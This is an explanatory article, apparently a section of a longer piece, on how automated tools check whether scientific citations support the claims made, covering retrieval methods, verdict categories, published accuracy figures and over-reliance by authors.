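The lookup has to tolerate harmless differences, and *CiteAudit* (2026) gives its model rules for this. Initials can match full first names, and a preprint counts as the same work as the published article, even if their dates are up to two years apart. The model must reject a reference if the only trace of it is in another paper's reference list, because authors sometimes copy references from each other, and a web search for a fabricated paper may well find somebody else citing it.

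The instructions in *CiteCheck* (2026) tell the model to judge a reference by its title and authors, whatever the link leads to. This is because a language model can attach a real DOI to an invented title, and a tool that only tested the link would approve the reference.

The checker then needs the text of the paper. RefVerifier first looks in files it already has or the user has uploaded, then tries a series of free sources and stops at the first valid PDF. In a test on 992 references, it obtained only 58% of the papers, and only 35% of the biomedical ones, because of paywalls and missing identifiers.

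Citation Checker also compares the title on the PDF's first page with the reference, since a search can return the wrong file. In an audit, Mocan and colleagues confirmed that 93% of the downloaded PDFs were the cited work. If the other 7% were wrong and the tool could open 35 of a manuscript's 60 references, it would check two or three against the wrong paper and probably report errors that don't exist.

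### Finding the passage

A paper may have several hundred sentences, and the claim may depend on one of them. A system can save time by starting with the abstract and opening the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the question. FirstPrinciples, a research organisation, ran two versions of such a system on 3,293 and 4,611 pairs of claims and citations, and the abstract was enough for most of them. The pairs that needed the full text were about specific experimental results, numerical limits or details of the method. But abstracts leave out many of a study's limitations, so a claim can agree with the abstract and still overstate the results.

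RefVerifier has two ways to search a full text. The older one cuts the paper into overlapping groups of three sentences, or five if the claim is about a cause or a prediction. It ranks the groups once by how close their meaning is to the claim and once by how many keywords they share with it. A standard formula then combines the two ranks, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k + r_1} + \frac{1}{k + r_2}$$

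The constant $k$ is usually 60. A passage that ranks first by meaning and eighth by keywords scores 0.0311, while one that ranks third on both scores 0.0317. The formula favours passages that rank fairly high on both lists over those that rank very high on only one. A slower model then reads the claim alongside each of the top-scoring passages and puts them in their final order.

RefVerifier now skips these steps by default. It gives the whole paper to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which picks out the passages and gives the verdict in a single step. Mocan and colleagues tested both methods on full papers. The new method had a correct passage among its first three for 68% of claims, compared with 69% for the best version of the old method. The new method is simpler but no better at finding evidence in a long text. When it was given only abstracts, it had a correct passage among its first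 three for 98% of claims.

### Why is the comparison hard?

Suppose the tool has found the right sentence. This one is invented, and is about amyloid plaques, clumps of protein associated with Alzheimer's disease:

> Among 48 mice, those that slept less had more amyloid plaques (r = −0.41), and in people such plaques are known to appear years before memory loss [12].

The correlation coefficient, r, ranges from −1 to 1. It is negative here because the mice that slept less had more plaques. Four manuscripts cite the paper for different claims.

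| Claim | Does the paper support it? |
|---|---|
| "Mice that sleep less tend to have more amyloid plaques." | Yes |
| "Lack of sleep causes amyloid plaques in mice." | Only in part, because the paper reports a correlation |
| "People who sleep less tend to have more amyloid plaques." | No, because the measurements come from mice |
| "Amyloid plaques appear years before memory loss in people." | The paper states this, but the evidence is in its reference 12 |

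All four claims use much the same words as the source, so a tool that measured only similarity would have trouble telling them apart.

The second claim turns a correlation into a cause. Plaques might disturb sleep instead, or older mice might have both more plaques and worse sleep. But the checker can't tell from the source sentence alone whether the claim is wrong. If the researchers had picked half of the mice at random and kept them awake, they could have written nearly the same sentence about their results, and the causal claim would be reasonable. The checker has to find out how they did the experiment, which the methods section usually describes. A tool that passes only the three best-matching passages to the model may leave that section out.

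The third claim extends the result to people. This error is easy to catch here because the sentence includes the word "mice". But many papers name the species once and then write about "animals", "subjects" or "the short-sleep group". A passage from such a paper, like "the short-sleep group had more plaques", would seem to support the claim about people.

Studies of people have also linked poor sleep to amyloid plaques, so the third claim may well be true. Mocan and colleagues distinguish fact-checking, which tests whether a claim is true, from checking whether the cited source supports it. A model that learned of the human studies in training could approve the citation because those studies support the claim, even if the cited paper doesn't. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the developers instruct Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes the comparison, to use only the attached paper. This should help,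 but the model could still draw on what it learned in training. The author can easily fix the citation by replacing it with one of the human studies.

The fourth claim is a secondary citation, and a checker could easily approve it because the paper does contain the statement. To check it properly, the tool has to detect the "[12]", open that paper and repeat the check there, which means another download and perhaps another paywall. Skipping this step can let unsupported claims spread. Mocan and colleagues cite research by Greenberg on an unsupported claim about muscle damage that spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority only because authors kept citing it. A tool that checked each citation separately could have approved many of them, since the cited papers often did make the claim.

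A checker can make a similar mistake with numbers. The claim "Mice that slept less had 41% more plaques" has the same digits as the source, which reports a correlation of −0.41. That correlation means that differences in sleep account for about 17% of the variation in plaques (0.41 squared). It doesn't measure how many more plaques the short sleepers had.

RefVerifier applies a more lenient standard when it finds softening words in a claim, such as "suggests" and "may indicate". "Lack of sleep may contribute to plaques in mice" is a fair claim about this paper. But "may" makes almost any claim hard to refute, so a tool that is too lenient about it will miss exaggerations.

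### Verdicts and evidence

RefVerifier gives one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported or not enough information. "Partially supported" covers small overstatements, missing nuances and changes of scope, so the claims about causes and about people could both get this verdict. "Not supported" requires evidence against the claim. "Not enough information" means the tool couldn't reach a confident verdict from the paper.

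None of these definitions clearly covers a paper that has nothing to do with the claim. The sources in the Korsakoff's syndrome example from the previous section don't contradict the claim, so RefVerifier would probably return "not enough information", the same verdict it would give an ambiguous paper. An author who looked only at the "not supported" verdicts would then miss one of the worst errors in the manuscript. The checker in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* has a separate "unrelated" verdict for such papers, in addition to supported, weakly supported, partially supported and contradicted.

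A report should also show whether the tool read the paper and found no support for the claim, or couldn't open the paper. In the first case, the claim may need a new citation, and in the second, someone with a subscription needs to check the paper.

The reason for a verdict is often more useful than the verdict. If the tool only labels the claim about causes "partially supported", the author has to reread the paper to find out what is wrong. An explanation that the researchers observed the mice without controlling their sleep, with a link to the methods section, would let the author correct the sentence in a minute. RefVerifier shows the manuscript next to its verdicts and explanations, and clicking on a piece of evidence opens the cited paper at the highlighted passage. Some of the "supported" verdicts are worth checking this way too.

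RefVerifier took a median of about 11 minutes per manuscript, typically spending most of that time finding and downloading papers. The manuscripts had a median of about 60 claims. A person who spent five minutes on each of 60 claims would need five hours, so an automatic check could save a lot of time even if the author then spent an hour reviewing the results.

### Turner's skill

Turner's skill gives a general-purpose agent instructions for three stages of checking. In the first, which requires only the manuscript, the agent checks that every citation in the text has an entry in the reference list and that every entry is cited. It also looks for duplicates and for numbers or years that don't match.

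In the second stage, it checks each reference's title, authors, journal, date and DOI against Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Europe PMC, PubMed, arXiv, DataCite (a registry best known for datasets) and other databases. In the third, it tries to get the full text from Europe PMC, arXiv, another free copy or a folder of PDFs on the user's computer. It then reads the relevant passages and looks for particular faults:

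- claims stronger than the evidence
- a different species or group of people
- numbers that don't match
- causal claims based on correlations
- misquotations
- a different paper by the same authors

The list covers the invented claims about causes and about people. Turner doesn't mention secondary citations, so the skill might approve the fourth claim.

The skill accepts Word, PDF and LaTeX files, among others, and produces its report as a spreadsheet, a text file and a web page. Turner lists Claude, ChatGPT, Claude Code and Codex as the products the skill runs in, but not Antigravity.

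Turner tried Citation Checker on an early draft of an article about moving between universities and industry. It reported one major problem and five minor ones. The major problem was the mix-up between two articles by Vicens and Bourne. A passage about agreeing with a possible collaborator on what each person will contribute and publish cited *Ten Simple Rules To Combine Teaching and Research* (2009) instead of *Ten Simple Rules for a Successful Collaboration* (2007).

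Both articles are real, have the same authors, and appeared in the same series in the same journal. The 2009 reference could have passed the first two stages, because its only fault was that it was the wrong article. The skill had to compare the subject of the sentence with the subject of the paper. This was fairly easy, since the title alone shows that the 2009 article is about teaching. The minor problems included a few claims that were somewhat stronger than their sources, and these are harder to judge.

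Turner's demonstration covers one draft and doesn't show how many errors the skill missed. To find out, someone would have to check every citation in the draft by hand, or plant errors in it and see how many the skill reports.

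## How far can an automatic citation check be trusted?

Test results for Google's Citation Checker are unconfirmed, so the evidence comes from similar systems. One of the newer checkers agrees with a human reader on about 70% of citations in real manuscripts. Such tools do best when a short claim flatly contradicts an abstract, and much worse on subtle exaggerations.

### What have tests found?

Many of the tests use SciFact, a dataset from 2020. Each item pairs a claim with a paper's abstract and a label stating whether the abstract supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, 2026). Checking these items is easier than checking a manuscript because somebody has already reduced the citing sentence to a single claim, and an abstract is short.

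Mocan and colleagues tested the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Terra, the model in their tool RefVerifier, on SciFact and three other datasets. They gave the model the passages that contained the evidence, so a wrong verdict could only come from comparing the claim with the evidence. RefVerifier has a "partially supported" verdict that the datasets lack, so they scored each test twice, counting partial support once as support and once as not enough information.

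| Dataset | Source of the wrong claims | Accuracy if partial counts as support | Accuracy if partial counts as not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Contradictions labelled by people | 91% | 65% |
| SCitance | GPT-3.5 reversed real citing sentences | 78% | 60% |
| Citation-Integrity | Errors in published biomedical papers | 72% | 32% |
| SciCiteVal | Researchers distorted real citations | 66% | 39% |

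Citation-Integrity is the closest match to Citation Checker's job because its citations come from published papers and its evidence comes from full texts. The model also had the right passages in this test, so poor searching can't explain why it scored 72%, compared with 91% on SciFact. The citation errors were harder to judge because only some were flat contradictions, while others were claims that were oversimplified or had only weak support.

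Accuracy drops further when the tool has to find the relevant passages in a full text. On 100 of these citations, the model scored 72% or 73% when given the right passages, and 59% to 64% when given the three passages the tool found. Letting the model reason for longer made little difference. A smaller and cheaper model, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 54% to 58% with the tool's passages.

Huang and colleagues tried three ways of adding text from the full paper to the abstract. Adding the sentences closest in meaning to the abstract worked better than adding those closest to the claim or adding everything. But most of their items came from SciFact, where the abstract was supposed to settle the claim. For a claim about a number in a table, sentences that resemble the abstract would probably be the wrong ones to add.

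Partial support causes trouble in all of these tests. On Citation-Integrity, changing how "partially supported" verdicts are counted lowered the score by 40 points. That can only happen if the model gave this verdict for at least 40% of the citations, all of which the dataset labels as supported. An author who reviewed every such verdict would have a lot to read. In a dataset of 222 real citations, Huang and colleagues counted partial support as contradiction because they wanted to find errors of any size. The same model could therefore get very different scores on the same citations, depending on how the testers count partial support.

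Accuracy alone can also make a useless tool look better than it is. *Peerify* (2026) tested how well models could judge whether peer reviewers' claims about a paper were true according to that paper. An older type of model got 51% of one set right, but its macro-F1 was only 0.23. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each verdict, then averages those scores equally, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. A program that picked one of the three verdicts and gave it to every claim could get the same accuracy and macro-F1. The best language models reached a macro-F1 of 0.45 to 0.50 on claims that could be settled from the paper.

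The test closest to real use has a similar weakness. Mocan and colleagues ran all of RefVerifier on eight manuscripts with 145 citations. One person had labelled the citations without seeing the tool's verdicts, which matched 71% of the labels. Most of the mismatches were citations that the person labelled "supported" and the tool labelled "partially supported" (25 of 118). If 118 is the number that the person labelled "supported", a tool that approved everything would have scored 81% without catching any errors. The 71% is therefore poor evidence of how well RefVerifier catches them.

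Reviewers who tried RefVerifier found that small differences in terminology often led to a false verdict of "partially supported". In some cases a paywall limited the tool to the first pages of a paper, and it then wrongly reported "not supported".

For an author, the most useful figure is recall, the share of errors caught. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) measures it by planting errors in legal citations. The models caught nearly all of the easy errors. In the hard ones, the citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong place in it. The scientific equivalent is citing the right paper for a result that it reports about a different group of patients. The models caught 37% to 61% of the hard errors in judges' opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. Higher recall came with more false alarms, and no model did well on both.

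### How often do people agree with each other?

When a tool and a person disagree, sometimes the person is wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. The sentences came from 45 AI systems that answered questions using web pages. GPT-4o and the judges chose the same label (full, partial or no support) for 56% of the pairs. They would have agreed on about 34% by chance, given how often each of them used the three labels.

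GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges. It answered "no support" for 18% of the pairs, while they did so for 35%. In one example, the sentence described a singer as having become "less naive and more discerning" in her relationships, and the passage quoted somebody saying she was now "way less naive". The human judge chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support", which seems the better label.

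Another person then reassessed 537 pairs as part of a study of the disagreements. On the scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), this person's agreement was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original judges. Both values are low, presumably because the sample focused on difficult pairs, but they suggest that the original judges made many of the mistakes and that the 56% score understates how well GPT-4o did.

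Experts in medicine agree more often. HLTH (2026) reports on VeriFact, a system that checks statements about patients against their health records. Its dataset has more than 13,000 statements about 100 patients, each reviewed by at least three clinicians. VeriFact's results matched the clinicians' on 93.2% of the statements, while the highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%.

Despite that comparison, VeriFact may be no better than a single clinician. If each clinician is right about 94% of the time and makes mistakes independently, two clinicians choosing between two verdicts will agree on about 88.5% of statements. The majority of three clinicians will be right about 99% of the time, so a fourth, equally accurate clinician would agree with the majority on about 93%. If VeriFact's 93.2% is agreement with a majority of this kind, it is about as good as one clinician. That is still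 impressive, but health records are a different kind of source from scientific papers.

### How many of the flags are right?

A hypothetical tool checks a manuscript in which 20 of the 200 citations are wrong. It catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 10% of the 180 good ones.

$$0.8 \times 20 = 16 \text{ correct flags} \qquad 0.1 \times 180 = 18 \text{ false alarms}$$

The author gets 34 flags, of which 16 are right, so the precision is 47%. The other 166 citations pass, but 4 of them are wrong. A citation that passes therefore has a 2.4% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before the check. At five minutes each, reviewing the flags takes just under three hours, while reviewing all 200 would take almost 17.

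As noted earlier, precision falls when fewer of the citations are wrong. If a share $w$ of the citations is wrong, and the tool catches a share $r$ of the wrong ones and flags a share $f$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,w}{r\,w + f\,(1-w)}$$

The table keeps the same tool and the same 200 citations and gives averages.

| Share wrong | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Errors missed |
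|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 16 | 67% | 8 |
| 10% | 16 | 18 | 47% | 4 |
| 5% | 8 | 19 | 30% | 2 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 19.8 | 7% | 0.4 |

At 8%, the average rate of serious errors in medical papers, about 41% of the flags would be correct. A careful author will find that most of the flags are false, and may conclude that the tool is bad even though it works as well for them as for everybody else.

Reducing false alarms helps precision more than catching more errors does. If the tool in the example caught all 20 wrong citations, its precision would rise from 47% to 53%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the good citations instead of 10%, its precision would rise to 64%. The assumed false-alarm rate of 10% may be too low. RefVerifier labeled 25 of 118 apparently good citations (21%) "partially supported". At that rate, the author would get 38 false alarms and the tool's precision would be 30%.

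The problem is worse for fabricated references because they are so rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check only a reference's details, such as its title and authors. The 12 language models in its main comparison wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the real references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones. If one reference in 1,000 is fabricated, it would wrongly flag about 160 real references for every fabricated one. ICLR, an AI conference, ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

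Giving a model more tools doesn't always fix this. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three databases, the share of bad references it caught rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarms also rose, from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Running ordinary code first and passing only the uncertain references to a language model worked better. With Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, this method caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones. The team developed the code alongside the test, so it would probably do worse on other references.

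### Can a model check text by a similar model?

Many authors now draft with one model and may check the draft with the same model or a closely related one. If the model misread a paper while drafting, it may repeat the mistake while checking. Suppose the checker repeats the misreadings behind 10 of the 20 wrong citations in the example. It would then miss all 10 of those and 2 of the others, for a total of 12 instead of 4.

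Models share some weaknesses. In the legal test, they often accepted a passage because it was on the right topic, even though it didn't support the claim. A model with the same weakness could easily cite such a passage when writing. Kim and colleagues tested language models from seven developers and found that most were too quick to flag papers published after their training data ended, so switching to another company's model often wouldn't fix this. Reminding a model of its cutoff date reduced these false alarms, but mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict.

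An automatic check should be better at catching errors that come from not reading the source than errors that come from misreading it. Checking is usually considered easier than writing, because a model that writes from memory may attach a claim to the wrong paper, while a checker is given the paper and has to answer one narrow question. But the model may misunderstand a confusing table both when it writes and when it checks.

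Thakur and colleagues' results give the reply some support. They ranked the 45 AI systems by how well their citations supported their answers, once using GPT-4o's labels and once using human labels. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.79, so they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. If GPT-4o had strongly favoured systems built on models like itself, the rankings should have differed more.

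But leniency towards AI text in general wouldn't show up in a ranking, because it would raise every system's score. GPT-4o labelled 82% of the pairs as full or partial support, while the human judges labelled 65% that way. The gap could come from a blind spot GPT-4o shares with the systems it judged, or just from a looser idea of partial support. A cleaner experiment would give one checker three sets of citing sentences, written by its own model, by another company's model and by people, and compare its error rates on each. Until there are such results for Citation Checker, an author who drafts with Gemini has good reason to run the check with another company's model, and to use ordinary code for anything code can check.

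### Do people stop checking once a tool has approved?

A passed check may make an author less careful. Someone who would have reread all 50 papers may now open only the 34 that the tool flagged, and so overlook the four errors it missed in the other 16.

For a further 4,165 pairs in Thakur and colleagues' study, the human judges could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They agreed with GPT-4o on 72% of these pairs, compared with 56% when they worked from scratch. The labels evidently influenced the judges, although the two groups of pairs came from different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

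It is less clear that the influence was harmful. Since the person who reassessed the difficult pairs agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges, some of the changed labels were probably corrections. The judges also still disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels they saw, and they chose "no support" for 31% of the pairs, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. But these were trained judges whose whole job was to assess support, and an author checking a reference list just before a deadline has much less reason to question a pass.

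After 11 experienced peer reviewers tried RefVerifier, Mocan and colleagues asked them how they would use it. The typical reviewer would not accept a "supported" verdict without looking at it, and felt even more strongly about rechecking a "not supported" one. This is reassuring, but people's intentions after trying a new tool are a poor guide to their habits a year later. Only six of the 11 said they often look at cited sources when they review a paper.

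Whether over-reliance does harm depends on what the author would have done without the tool. An author who never rereads sources would publish all 20 errors, so trusting the tool completely and fixing what it finds reduces them to 4. An author who rereads all 200 sources and catches 95% of the errors would publish one. If this author starts rereading only the flagged papers because of the tool, the published paper will have more errors, although checking will take far less time.

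Random spot checks can easily miss bad citations. If the author rereads 30 of the 166 passed citations at random, which takes two and a half hours, the chance of picking at least one of the four bad ones is only about 55%. The author would do better to check the citations that the paper's argument depends on. To reduce the influence of the tool's verdict, the author can read the cited passage and judge the citation before looking at the verdict. A journal that uses such a tool could also occasionally plant a few known errors in test manuscripts to see whether its editors still catch them.

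### What does a passed check leave open?

A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong. A hurried reader could take the phrase "verify citations" in Mazumdar and colleagues' announcement of Citation Checker to mean that the tool also verifies facts.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation from AI, separates whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Working links show only that the sources exist. The article cites tests with a system called SourceCheckup, in which medical answers with valid links often weren't fully supported by the linked pages, even when the model had searched for its sources. A checker like Google's is meant to test whether the source supports the claim. Whether the source is adequate depends on things like the study's design, its age and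 the people it covered.

The cited study may be wrong. If 20 teams test a drug that does nothing, on average one of them will get a result that passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A manuscript that cites only that trial will pass the check, because the paper does report an effect. A tool that opens one cited paper at a time will miss the other 19. To find them, the author needs to search the whole literature.

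An accurate source can also go out of date. A 1998 survey may support the statement that about a quarter of American adults smoke, but the share has since roughly halved. The citation should pass the check if the manuscript gives the year. If the manuscript uses the present tense, the tool has to flag the survey as out of date, even though nothing in the survey's text shows that the figure has changed.

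Retractions are the easiest of these problems to detect automatically. When a journal retracts a paper, the text usually stays online, and copies downloaded earlier have no warning. A tool that reads only the text will approve the citation. Crossref distributes Retraction Watch's database of retractions for free, so a script can look up every reference in a manuscript within minutes. It is unconfirmed whether Citation Checker does this.

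VeriFact has the same limitation with health records. HLTH notes that VeriFact treats the record as the truth, although records can be incomplete or wrong. If a nurse entered the wrong allergy years ago, a new note that repeats it will pass the check. A clinician might catch the mistake by asking the patient. For a scientific claim, the nearest equivalent is to read a recent systematic review of the question, which is worth doing for the few claims that would change a paper's conclusions if they were false.
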